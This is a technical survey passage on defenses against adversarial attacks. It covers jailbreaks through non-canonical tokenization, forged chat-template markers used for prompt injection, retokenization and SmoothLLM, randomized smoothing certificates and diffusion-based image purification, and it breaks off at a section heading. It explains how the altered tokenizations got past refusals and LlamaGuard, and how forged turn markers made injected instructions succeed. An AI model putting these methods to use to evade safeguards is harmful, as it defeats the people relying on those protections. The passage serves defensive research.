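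GitHub's documentation for its Copilot coding agent describes filtering out hidden characters and HTML comments, neither of which readers see on a web page. According to Anthropic's documentation, the tool that runs Claude Code on GitHub strips content including invisible characters, HTML comments, image descriptions and hidden attributes. Anthropic warns there that new ways around the filter may emerge and recommends reviewing the raw text from outside contributors.

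Deleting every invisible character would damage some legitimate text, because Persian spelling uses a zero-width character and the flag emoji for Scotland and Wales contain tag characters. It also would not stop an injection written in visible text, which an automated agent may obey when no person is reading.

### One text, many token sequences

Before a language model processes a text, a *tokenizer* splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each token with a number. Most current models use byte-pair encoding, as described in *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025). To build the vocabulary, this method splits a large collection of text into bytes, then repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighboring tokens into a new token. To encode a new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order. The same text therefore always produces the same tokens,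 called its *canonical tokenization*.

Other token sequences can spell the same text, because the vocabulary still contains the smaller pieces. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) gives the example of "penguin". Llama 3's tokenizer splits it into "p" and "enguin", but "peng" and "uin" are also in the vocabulary. A seven-letter word can be split in six places, so it has up to 64 tokenizations, and the number grows exponentially with the length of the text.

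*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) defines the valid tokenizations of a text as all the token sequences that decode to it. Two token sequences are then equivalent if they decode to the same text, and encode(decode(t)) maps equivalent sequences to one canonical form by joining the tokens into text and tokenizing it again. The result decodes to the same text, so a second pass changes nothing.

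Geh and colleagues found that a model can understand an unusual tokenization of a harmful request and yet fail to refuse it. They searched for such tokenizations by repeatedly changing a few of the places where the request was split into tokens, but not its text, and keeping the change that made a compliant opening most probable. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how fully it complied. On one set of harmful requests, the attack raised Llama 3's average score from 0.02 to 0.28, compared with 0.07 for the automatic search for gibberish strings that Jain and colleagues had tested. On Gemma 2, it reached 0.15, while a different attack reached 0.43.

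The same tokenizations also helped harmful requests get past LlamaGuard, a separate model that classifies requests as safe or unsafe, although the search had not targeted it. LlamaGuard passed 3% of the requests in their canonical tokenization and 16% in the altered one.

Geh and colleagues suggest that a model learns what many tokenizations mean from the enormous amount of text in pretraining, while safety training uses far less text and covers little beyond the canonical form. If so, safety training hardens the model mainly on the distribution of canonically tokenized requests, and re-encoding an attack returns it to that distribution.

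They write that re-encoding completely solves the problem if no two tokens stand for the same string, but most deployed tokenizers have such duplicates. Gemma 2's has 8,381 pairs. These duplicates seem to be more of an information-loss problem than a security one. The tokenizer produces one fixed sequence for each text, so the attacker can't choose among them, but a user who deliberately supplied one of two duplicate tokens may get the other.

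Services that accept only text automatically re-encode every input. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing jailbreaks, explains that some token sequences that attacks find cannot come from any text. Earlier tools checked for this by re-encoding the attack string alone, so they missed tokens that merge across the boundary between it and the neighboring text. Checking the whole conversation ruled out another 2% of the candidates in 3,000 attack runs, and up to 15% in some cases.

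The attack therefore matters mainly for services that accept raw tokens, since anyone who has the model's parameters can train its refusals away instead.

### Forged markers

Re-encoding doesn't help when the canonical tokenization is the problem. A chatbot's input is one sequence in which reserved tokens mark where the system's instructions end, where the user's turn begins and which text came back from a tool. For models with public parameters, anyone can look up how these markers are spelled. Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) tested 256 deployed chat tokenizers in *Nameless Tokenization*, and every one converted a marker typed inside a user's message into the real reserved token.

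The usual fix is a setting that stops the tokenizer from converting text in messages into special tokens. This setting left 57% of the tokenizers open to forgery because it applies only to tokens labeled as special, and many models' markers for tool calls and reasoning lack that label.

Yang and colleagues instead use two encoders. One writes the genuine markers directly as reserved token numbers, and the other encodes messages and can't produce those numbers. They tested 16,415 altered spellings of the markers, using changes such as extra spaces and full-width letters. Without a defense, 27% still produced a reserved token. With the message encoder none did, as its design guarantees.

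This exact guarantee did little against some attacks. Averaged over five models, an injected instruction succeeded 62% of the time with no marker and 99.9% of the time after a forged user turn. When the forgery was blocked, the same text still succeeded 93% of the time, apparently because it looked like the start of a new turn. Blocking a forged system turn raised its success rate from 47% to 68%.

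The fix helped more when the prompt already had another defense. When a sentence in the system's instructions told the model to treat the user's message as data, a plain injection succeeded only 4% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B, but a forged turn still succeeded 98% of the time. Blocking the forgery cut that to 50%. Without any such sentence, the success rate of forged tool results fell from 33% to 7%, although almost all of the drop came from one of the two models tested.

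Yang and colleagues also measured how deleting or replacing the markers as text affects accuracy. They asked models to copy, count or edit passages containing markers, as a programmer working on chatbot software might. Accuracy was 60% with the new encoder, 23% to 24% when the markers were replaced with placeholders or look-alike characters, and 2% when a filter deleted them.

### Breaking tokens on purpose

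*Retokenization* deliberately departs from the canonical tokenization by splitting tokens into smaller ones. For example, "studying" might become "study" and "ing". Jain and colleagues proposed it as a defense in 2023, reasoning that an automatically optimized attack string depends on an exact combination of tokens, while an ordinary request should still work when its tokens are split. They used *BPE-dropout*, which randomly skips each merge with a set probability. A probability of 0 gives the normal tokenization, and a probability of 1 makes every character or byte a separate token.

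A skip probability of 0.4 worked best. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded with and without the attack string, averaged over four runs because the splits are random.

| Model | Attack string, normal tokens | Attack string, broken tokens | No attack string, normal tokens | No attack string, broken tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 52% | 6% | 11% |
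| Guanaco-7B | 95% | 52% | 31% | 33% |
| Falcon-7B | 70% | 78% | 78% | 73% |

If the known threat is a harmful request in broken tokens without the attack string, the residual gap is 41 percentage points for Vicuna and 19 for Guanaco. Falcon complied with most harmful requests anyway, so the map had few refusals to protect.

Breaking up the tokens also made Vicuna comply nearly twice as often with harmful requests that had no attack string. Jain and colleagues suspected that the models had learned to refuse only properly tokenized requests, which fits what Geh and colleagues found two years later. Retokenization damages the attack string, but it also moves the request out of the distribution on which the model learned to refuse, whereas canonicalization moves the request toward that distribution.

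Jain and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, using a string of single characters separated by spaces, which leaves few merges to skip. With retokenization applied, it succeeded 11% of the time on Vicuna and 50% on Guanaco, no better than the original attack. This result is weak evidence for the defense, because they built the string without retokenization in place and did not optimize it end to end.

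Ordinary answers got somewhat worse. In a standard comparison with another model's answers, Vicuna's win rate fell from 54% to 48% and Guanaco's from 53% to 49%. Breaking up tokens also uses more of a model's context window. The loss in performance varies widely by model. Zheng and colleagues found that, across 20 English benchmarks, Qwen 2.5 kept 93% of its normal performance when text was split randomly, Llama 3.1 kept 88% and OLMo 2 kept 73%. Some splits helped. Grouping digits in threes from the right instead of the left raised Llama 3.1's accuracy in adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers from 37% to 70%.

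Retokenization would reduce performance more for users of other languages. Ghosh and Jyothi tested 27 languages and found that random splits lowered performance by an average of 24% for Llama 3.1, 11% for Qwen 3 and 10% for Gemma 3. Performance fell most in languages that the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces. They left out nine languages, including Bengali and Tamil, because Qwen's normal tokenization of them was already close to single characters. Retokenization would change very little in such languages, so it could hardly disrupt an attack.

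Prompt injection is harder for retokenization to stop, since the injected instruction is usually in ordinary language and doesn't depend on exact tokens. In *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023) tested retokenization on GPT-4 with seven tasks, such as detecting spam and summarizing text. They scored each attack by how well GPT-4 performed the attacker's task instead of the user's. Retokenizing the data lowered the average score from 0.75 to about 0.41, ranging from 0.27 to 0.58 depending on the user's task. Without an attack, retokenization reduced GPT-4's accuracy at detecting spam from 92% to 71% and made its summaries worse.

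GPT-4's interface accepts only text, so the broken tokens presumably reached it as altered text, for instance with spaces between the pieces. That would change the input more than changing the tokens alone, which may explain part of both the protection and the damage.

*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) tested retokenization on 59 small models against 11 attacks. Retokenization reduced the average success rate to about 20% for most attacks, though some model families stayed between 20% and 60%. Part of this apparent safety came from models misunderstanding the requests. One model read "identity theft" as "identify the ft" and gave a harmless, irrelevant answer. A user with a legitimate question about identity theft could get the same useless answer.

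Jain and colleagues suggested training models on broken tokens so that they would also refuse requests tokenized that way. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, tested a related idea by fine-tuning a small Llama model on randomly tokenized questions about the letters in words. With the worst tokenization an attacker's search could find, the model answered 70% of the questions correctly, compared with 6% after ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy on normal tokens stayed about the same. The experiment covered multiple-choice questions, so whether refusals would improve as much remains untested.

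## Adding random noise of a known kind

Random retokenization comes with no proof of which attacks it stops. For images, a similar use of randomness does have a proof, and it covers every alteration below a certain size, including alterations that nobody has invented yet. Researchers call the method *randomized smoothing*. To classify an image with a classifier f and a noise level s, the defender takes three steps:

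- Add a random number to every color value in the image, drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s.
- Run f on the noisy copy and record its answer.
- Repeat many times with fresh noise and return the most common answer, or abstain if the vote is too close.

The map T adds the noise, and the hardened distribution consists of ordinary images with noise of that kind. Although the attacker chooses the alteration, the defender can train f on the noise beforehand because the defender chooses it. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes this as reducing the unsolved problem of resisting attacks to ordinary supervised learning, which researchers understand much better.

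The size of an alteration here is its *ℓ2 norm*, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the color values, which range from 0 to 1. An alteration of size 1 could turn a single value from 0 to 1, or change 1,000 values by 8 steps each on a 255-step brightness scale. A standard picture from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, has 150,528 color values, so noise with s = 0.25 has a total size of about 97. An alteration of size 0.5 seems negligible in comparison, and Cohen and colleagues suggest that the noise "drowns out" the attack.

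That is only partly right, because the attacker can put the whole alteration in one direction, and the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.25 in any one direction. The alteration therefore shifts the noisy copies by two standard deviations in that direction. The total variation distance between the noisy copies of the original and those of the altered image is 68%, which is too large for the general bound p + d + m to be very useful. The proof for randomized smoothing gives a stronger guarantee by also using the margin of the vote.

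### The certified radius

Let pA be the probability that f gives the most common answer on a noisy copy of x, and pB the probability that it gives the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that no alteration of x smaller than R can change the winner of the vote, where

R = (s/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area under the curve to its left. Suppose s = 0.25, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so R = 0.125 × 2.56, or about 0.32. Researchers call R the *certified radius*.

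A cruder argument uses only the total variation distance d. An alteration can lower the winner's share of the vote by at most d and raise the runner-up's by at most d, so the winner stays ahead as long as 0.9 − d > 0.1 + d, or d < 0.4. For two Gaussian clouds whose centers are r apart, d = 2Φ(r/2s) − 1, where Φ(z) is the fraction of the bell curve below z, and d reaches 0.4 when r is about 0.26.

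The cruder radius is smaller because d is the largest change in the probability of any event, and the probability that f gives the winning answer can't change by that much. When d is 0.4, the event that changes the most goes from a probability of 70% to 30%, but the winning answer starts at 90%. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst case for an event that starts at 90%. In that case, f gives the winning answer on one side of a flat boundary and the runner-up on the other, and the alteration points directly at the boundary. An alteration of size 0.26 then leaves the winner with 59% of the vote, and its share doesn't fall to 50% until the size reaches 0.32.

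The difference grows as the vote becomes more one-sided. At pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the certified radius R is 0.58 and the cruder argument gives 0.33. As pA approaches 100%, R grows without limit, while the cruder radius never passes 0.34.

A classifier with a flat boundary could exist, so nobody can prove a larger radius from pA and pB alone. Earlier proofs gave smaller radii. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) shows how many fewer images a looser proof can certify. It compares two defended classifiers that both get about 81% of images right on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Gaussian smoothing certified 76% of the images at a radius of 0.05. A method whose proof comes from differential privacy, a theory about limiting what a computation reveals about any one record, certified 52%.

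The defender has to estimate pA by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winner and another 100,000 to find a value that pA exceeds with 99.9% confidence. They set pB to one minus that value. Sampling also limits the radius the defender can certify to about 3.8 times s, or 0.95 at s = 0.25, even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer.

### Errors in noise and adversarial examples

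The flat boundary also helps explain why adversarial examples exist. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) starts with a linear classifier, whose boundary is exactly flat. If the classifier gets 1% of an image's noisy copies wrong at a noise level of 0.1, the nearest error is 0.1 × Φ⁻¹(0.99), or about 0.23, away from the clean image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, so a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away. An attacker who knows the right direction can therefore cause an error with a change about 24 times smaller than the noise.

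Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested whether the formula still holds for them. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network made errors 1% of the time, then searched for the nearest error with a standard attack. Most results for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were close to the linear prediction. The largest deviation was in an adversarially trained network, whose nearest errors were farther away than predicted.

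They also used a theorem that holds for any classifier. For a given error rate in noise, the typical noisy image is farthest from an error when the classifier's boundary is flat. So if a classifier gets 1% of noisy copies wrong at a noise level of 0.1, at least half of all the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error.

This theorem concerns noisy images, and for clean ones there is only a pattern with exceptions. For one photograph of a panda, the linear formula predicted that the network would classify the image as a poodle at a distance of 0.25. The search found such an error at 0.19, but it also found an error of another class at only 0.024. The pattern is still useful for checking defenses. Ford and colleagues found that measuring errors in noise can distinguish defenses that move errors farther away from those that only disrupt the calculations attackers use to search for them.

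### Denoising before classifying

Training f on noisy images takes a lot of compute and rules out using an existing classifier unchanged. *Denoised smoothing* instead passes each noisy image through a *denoiser*, a model that removes noise, before giving it to an ordinary classifier. The certificate remains valid because the theorem assumes nothing about f, so f can be the denoiser and classifier together. The map adds noise and then removes it, which should return every image to the clean distribution on which the classifier was trained. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) introduced the method with custom-trained denoisers and used it to defend commercial image-recognition services that could only be queried.

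Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a *diffusion model*, an image generator that learns by removing Gaussian noise at many levels. They find the training noise level that matches s, rescale the noisy image to match, and have the model estimate the clean image in a single step. Diffusion models take many steps to generate an image from scratch, but classification was more accurate when the model denoised in one step. They suspect that extra steps destroy information because each one adds a little new noise. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) also found that extra steps lowered accuracy on clean images.

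Researchers compare such systems by *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that the system classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. Unlike robust accuracy under a particular attack, it is a lower limit for all attacks of that size, apart from a small chance of sampling error. It can still mislead on its own. As *Revisiting Certified Defense* points out, a classifier that always gives the same answer gets a certificate at every radius, so certified accuracy needs to be read alongside ordinary accuracy. These are results for ImageNet:

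| Date | What classifies the noisy copies | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | A classifier trained on noisy images | 49% | 37% |
| 2020 | A custom denoiser and an ordinary classifier | 33% | 14% |
| 2022 | A diffusion model and an ordinary classifier | 71% | 54% |
| November 2024 | The same, with the classifier fine-tuned on well-denoised images | 72% | 60% |
| January 2025 | One model that denoises and classifies in a single pass | 64% | 51% |
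| September 2025 | A diffusion model and a classifier fine-tuned on its worst errors | 74% | 64% |

Most of the progress between 2019 and 2022 came from making fewer mistakes on images that had not been attacked. The error rate on these images, which is the known-threat failure rate, fell from 33% for the 2019 system to 17% for the 2022 system. The upper bound on the residual gap for alterations up to 0.5 fell from 18 percentage points to 12.

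The 2024 result comes from *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, which excluded images from training if denoising had changed what they seemed to show. The highest figures come from *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) and are based on only 100 test images. The 74% therefore has a margin of error of about nine points, so it isn't clearly better than the 72% from 2024, which is based on 1,000 images.

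Hedayatnia and colleagues have a good explanation for the remaining errors. The denoiser never estimates the noise perfectly, and the errors in its estimate stay in the image. The map's output is therefore slightly outside the distribution the classifier was trained on, and the difference grows with s. In their comparison, an ordinary classifier reached 62% at a radius of 0.5, while one fine-tuned on such errors reached 74%.

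In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) used a diffusion model as the classifier itself. On CIFAR-10, they certified more than 80% of images at a radius of 0.25 and more than 70% at 0.5, compared with 61% and 43% for Cohen and colleagues in 2019.

Raising the noise level s allows larger radii but hides more of the picture, which lowers accuracy at small radii. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second model to set the noise level for each image. Because an attacker could try to manipulate that setting, the method also smooths the second model and certifies only the smaller of the two radii. On ImageNet, this improved certified accuracy by a relative 9% at a radius of 0.5 and 17% at 1.0, with about 60% more computation.

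### Random changes to text

A defender can add noise to text by replacing some characters at random, since characters can't be changed by small amounts the way pixels can. SmoothLLM, which Alexander Robey and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes several copies of a prompt and randomly changes a fixed share of the characters in each. It runs the language model on every copy, checks whether each answer complies with a harmful request, and returns one of the answers in the majority.

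Its guarantee assumes that the attack string is *k-unstable*, meaning that the jailbreak fails exactly when at least k of the string's characters change. Suppose a string of 100 characters stops working after five changes, and each character has a 10% chance of changing. The jailbreak then fails on about 98% of copies. With a majority vote over five copies, it succeeds only about once in 8,000 attempts.

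SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes that changing a few characters breaks the attack. This is true of strings from the automatic search that Jain and colleagues tested, and SmoothLLM stops nearly all of them. But attackers design their own prompts, and the guarantee doesn't apply to a prompt that still works with typing errors. Cohen and colleagues' theorem doesn't have this weakness, because it covers every alteration smaller than the certified radius.

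Fluent jailbreaks often survive the noise, since a language model can understand a persuasive story even when a tenth of its letters are wrong. In JailbreakBench, a public benchmark that Patrick Chao and colleagues released in 2024, SmoothLLM stopped almost all the gibberish strings on Vicuna. But PAIR, an attack in which one language model writes and revises readable prompts for another, still succeeded about half the time.

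Voting can help an attack of this kind. If a prompt works on 60% of altered copies, it succeeds in a majority vote of five copies 68% of the time. The known threat here is a harmful request with random typing errors, so the defense can't be more reliable than the model is at refusing such requests. The changes can also spoil legitimate prompts, particularly code and arithmetic, where one wrong character may change the right answer.

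### Limits of the guarantee

The certificates for images cover only small alterations in the ℓ2 norm. At a radius of 3, Hedayatnia and colleagues could certify only 29% of images. Changing a patch of 20 by 20 pixels from white to black, as a small sticker might, is an alteration of size about 35. Changing every color value in an ImageNet picture by 4 of the 255 brightness steps is hard to see, but its size is about 6. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, cite such imperceptible attacks beyond the certified radius, along with the computation certification requires, as reasons to study defenses without certificates.

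Certification is slow. Certifying one ImageNet picture took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) reports 52 minutes for a method that denoises in several steps and takes several votes on each noisy copy. The paper's own model, listed in the table, denoises and classifies in a single pass and took 6 to 101 seconds, depending on its size and the number of copies.

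A defender who wants only an answer, and not the certified radius for that picture, can use far fewer copies without making the smoothed classifier less robust. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' classifier took 0.15 seconds per picture, was right 65% of the time, and abstained on 12% of ordinary pictures. An attacker could make it abstain much more often with an alteration just inside the certified radius, where the vote is nearly tied. That wouldn't produce a wrong answer, but it could make a service unusable.

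Several newer methods need less computation. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) smooths a model's internal representation of the image instead of its final answer. With eight noisy copies, this added about 0.36 seconds per image for LLaVA, a language model that also accepts images. Under three attacks, smoothing alone raised LLaVA's accuracy from 4–8% to 66–70%, and adding a denoiser and another corrective component raised it to 87–90%. These figures measure resistance to only those three attacks, so they aren't comparable with certified accuracy.

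*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the noisy runs by approximating the network as linear near the image and calculating how noise would affect its output. This made certification up to 494 times faster on small devices. However, the original theorem concerns the network's actual votes under noise, so the new certificate is only as reliable as the approximation.

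*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids noise by building a network whose output can't change by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Dividing the top class's lead over the runner-up by that multiple gives a certified radius with no sampling and no chance of error. Earlier networks of this type were small and inaccurate, but *LipNeXt* trains versions with one to two billion parameters and improves on the earlier ones by up to 8% at a radius of 1 on ImageNet. However, the defender has to build the classifier this way, while randomized smoothing can protect an existing one.

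A certificate of this kind guarantees only that small alterations won't change the answer, not that the answer is right. If a malicious developer has corrupted f around a chosen image so that it gives the wrong answer on 99% of the noisy copies at s = 0.25, the defender will certify that wrong answer within a radius of 0.58. Goldwasser and colleagues add that an attacker can do the same without controlling the training, by poisoning the data that an honest developer trains on.

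## Cleaning images with generative models

Randomized smoothing needs many noisy copies of each image, and its guarantee covers only small alterations. *Purification* has no such guarantee but usually processes each image only once. A generative model trained to produce images like those in a large collection rebuilds the input to remove or weaken adversarial changes, and the classifier receives only the rebuilt image.

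Natural images fill only a thin surface, called a *manifold*, within the space of all possible images. A CIFAR-10 picture, for example, consists of 3,072 numbers, and almost any 3,072 numbers chosen at random look like static. A classifier learns from images on this surface, so its answers are unreliable just off the surface. If adversarial examples lie just off the surface, a defender could turn each one back into an ordinary image by moving it to a nearby point on the surface.

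### From autoencoders to diffusion models

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) used detectors to reject images far from the manifold of ordinary images and a "reformer" to move closer ones back to it. The reformer is an *autoencoder*, a network that learns to reproduce its input from a simpler internal description. Because it is trained only on ordinary images, it tends to reproduce the picture and drop whatever doesn't belong in an ordinary image. When the attacker knew the classifier but not the defense, accuracy on handwritten digits stayed above 99% for nine of ten attacks. When the attacker also knew the autoencoder, accuracy fell to zero. Picking one of several autoencoders at random for each input brought accuracy back to 80%, as long as the attacker couldn't predict the choice.

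*PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) used a model that assigns a probability to every image. Adversarial examples were typically several orders of magnitude less probable than ordinary images. The purifier replaces each color value in turn with the most probable one within a set distance of the original. This raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under the strongest attack tested from 32% to 70%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) later cut that accuracy to 9% with an end-to-end attack.

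They also found a complication for the original idea: random noise of the same size pushes images off the training distribution too, but fools the classifier far less often. So an image isn't adversarial just because it is improbable. The direction of the change also matters, and a purifier could make an image much more probable while leaving some of the change in the harmful direction.

*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) cleans images with a generator, a network that turns a short list of random numbers into an image. Starting from several random guesses, it searches for the list whose image is closest to the input, and gives that image to the classifier in place of the input. The classifier therefore receives only images that the generator can produce. If the generator can't produce what the input shows, the closest image may show something else. The experiments used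 small grayscale pictures of digits and clothes, which are easy to generate.

Nie and colleagues blamed the weak results of early purifiers on the generative models of the time, some of which left out whole kinds of images while others produced poor ones. Both problems were less severe in diffusion models. One test used an attack designed for purifiers against a classifier that detected glasses in portraits. The classifier's accuracy was 0% with one older type of generative model, 75% with the best generator of the Defense-GAN type, and 91% with DiffPure, the group's 2022 diffusion method.

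### How diffusion purification works

DiffPure takes a diffusion model that someone has already trained to generate images, and it leaves the classifier unchanged. It begins by mixing the image with noise:

x(t\*) = √α(t\*) · x + √(1 − α(t\*)) · ε

Here x is the image the defender received, and ε is a fresh random number for each color value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The setting t\*, between 0 and 1, determines how far the image moves toward pure noise. α falls from 1 at t = 0 to almost 0 at t = 1. At t\* = 0.1, α is about 0.90 with the usual settings, so the method multiplies the image by 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. Since color values run from −1 to 1 in this formula, the noise is about five times as large as an attack that changes every color value by 8 of the 255 brightness steps.

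The learned *reverse process* then runs from t\* back to 0. At each step, a network estimates the noise in the current image and the method removes a little of it, which is equivalent to moving the image in the direction that makes it more probable. The standard version, DDPM, also adds a little fresh noise at every step, while a variant called DDIM does not. To generate a new picture, a diffusion model starts from pure noise at t = 1. Starting at 0.1 instead leaves the large shapes in place, and the model fills in the fine detail.

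Nie and colleagues used t\* = 0.1 for most CIFAR-10 tests and 0.15 for ImageNet. The best value on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.075 to 0.15 depending on the attack, and was highest for an attack that shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their colors. A defender who doesn't know which attack is coming has to choose one value in advance.

Even so, one setting can defend against different kinds of attack. With t\* = 0.125, DiffPure kept at least 55% accuracy against each of the three kinds tested. A network adversarially trained against one kind kept 49% accuracy against it but only 5% against shifted pixels. Later attacks showed that DiffPure's figures were too high. Nie and colleagues also acknowledge that diffusion models are sensitive to color, so the method can't defend against color corruptions.

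### What the theorem proves

Suppose a defender adds the same amount of noise to clean images and attacked ones. Nie and colleagues prove that as the noise increases, the difference between the two distributions shrinks steadily until they are identical. They measure this difference by *KL divergence*, which is zero only when two distributions are the same.

Adding noise reduces d in the bound p + d + m, but the theorem doesn't give the rate. It also compares whole populations of images, while an attacker needs only one image that works. For a single image, the formula for two Gaussian clouds from the previous section gives the distance. A typical attack on CIFAR-10 within the limit of 8 brightness steps has an ℓ2 size of about 1.08. At t\* = 0.1, the total variation distance between noisy copies of the original and noisy copies of the attacked image is 99.8%, so someone who knew the direction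 of the attack could almost always tell them apart. Reducing the distance to 10% would take noise with a standard deviation more than four times the range from black to white, which would destroy the picture.

The reverse process can still bring the two images together, so this calculation doesn't rule the method out, but it does mean that the added noise alone can't be removing the attack. In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that DiffPure depends on the distributions of clean and attacked images being nearly the same after noise is added, but that they remain noticeably different.

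Another theorem by Nie and colleagues limits how far the purified image can be from the clean original. The limit is the size of the attack plus two terms that grow with t\*, so it is never smaller than the attack. For a CIFAR-10 image at t\* = 0.1, one of those terms is more than 13, about 12 times the size of the attack. Neither theorem shows that the purified image keeps its class. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) make this point about the first theorem in *NADD*. With too much noise, the reverse process can turn a picture of one thing into a convincing picture of another, which raises m, the probability that the map changes the right answer.

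### How much noise to add

Li and colleagues measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10. They varied the number of forward steps, where 100 steps correspond to t\* = 0.1, and ran the reverse process in five DDIM steps. The attacker knew the whole defense and could change each color value by up to 8 brightness levels. The residual gap is the difference between the two accuracies.

| Forward steps | Accuracy on clean images | Robust accuracy | Residual gap (points) |
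| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 92.38% | 42.16% | 50 |
| 110 | 91.21% | 43.75% | 47 |
| 120 | 91.01% | 44.53% | 46 |
| 130 | 89.84% | 47.85% | 42 |
| 140 | 89.45% | 48.43% | 41 |
| 150 | 87.89% | 49.02% | 39 |

Going from 100 steps to 150 raises robust accuracy by about seven points and lowers accuracy on ordinary images by more than four. The last ten steps lower accuracy on ordinary images by 1.6 points and raise robust accuracy by only 0.6, a gain well within the margin of error. Nie and colleagues found that robust accuracy eventually falls as t\* increases, because the attacked pictures also lose their content.

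The number of reverse steps mattered much less. With DDIM, robust accuracy was 41% whether the reverse process took 100 steps or one, and clean accuracy fell only from 93.5% to 91.8%. Purification can therefore use much less compute. The result also suggests that a long reverse process had looked robust in earlier tests partly because attackers lacked the compute to calculate gradients through it.

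### Do purified images move back?

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, tested the usual explanation. They attacked CIFAR-10 images, purified them and measured the ℓ2 distance to the clean originals. Purification increased the average distance from 1.077 to 3.641 with DDPM and from 1.080 to 2.810 with DDIM. With DDPM, it lowered a visual similarity score, on which identical images get 1, from 0.965 to 0.796. The distance also grew on ImageNet, under other attacks, and when they replaced the attack with random noise.

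Purification doesn't restore the original picture. That alone doesn't mean the reduction fails, because the classifier doesn't need the original. A purifier could redraw every hair on a dog and produce an image far from the original photograph that is still an ordinary picture of a dog.

A better test of the reduction is whether purified attacks resemble clean images as a group. Liu and Wei measured this with the Fréchet Inception distance, a standard score for how closely one collection of images resembles another. Purification brought the attacked images closer to the clean ones by this score, but across different purifiers and noise levels, a smaller distance did not consistently go with higher robust accuracy. The score summarizes whole collections, so it can miss a small change aimed at one classifier.

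### Compression

Purifying the same image twice gives two different results, because the method draws new random numbers each time. Liu and Wei separated the effect of this randomness from that of the input. They purified a clean image and slightly altered copies, each about 1.0 away from it, using the same random numbers for all of them. The results lay within a radius of about 0.24. When the random numbers varied, the radius grew to 3.28, almost regardless of whether the input varied too. By their measure, the random numbers affected the result about 170 times as much as the alterations did.

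The shrinkage with fixed random numbers gives real protection. Liu and Wei define the *compression rate* as the distance between two purified images divided by the distance between the inputs. At a rate of 0.24, an attack of size 1 moves the purified image by only 0.24, so it succeeds only if the classifier makes an error within that distance of the purified clean image.

A simple case shows how a diffusion model compresses. If images form a bell-shaped cloud with variance 1 in a wide direction and 0.01 in a thin one, a step of size h toward more probable images multiplies a displacement along either direction by 1 − h/variance. With h = 0.005, each step halves a displacement along the thin direction but shrinks one along the wide direction by only 0.5%. After ten steps, 0.1% of the displacement along the thin direction remains, compared with 95% along the wide one.

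Natural images seem to have this shape. Liu and Wei cite estimates that natural images vary along only about 30 to 45 independent directions, so their distribution is thin in nearly all the others. The idea from 2017 was therefore partly right, because the model removes most of a change off the manifold. But it largely preserves changes along the manifold, because natural images differ from one another in this way.

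Nearly all the compression comes from the reverse process. The forward process shrinks differences only to about 90% of their size, because it multiplies the image by a number slightly below 1 and adds the same noise to every copy. The table compares three versions at the same noise setting, with the random numbers fixed and known to the attacker. Liu and Wei predicted the robust accuracy without attacking the purifier, by combining the compression rate with measurements of how large a change the classifier alone can withstand.

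| Version | Compression rate | Predicted robust accuracy | Measured robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DDPM | 0.231 | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| DDPM, reverse process only | 0.195 | 40.9% | 34.9% |
| DDIM | 0.281 | 10.6% | 10.9% |

The predictions rank the three versions correctly and come within six points of the measurements. The most robust version skips the forward noise, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that this noise is what removes the attack.

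### Randomness

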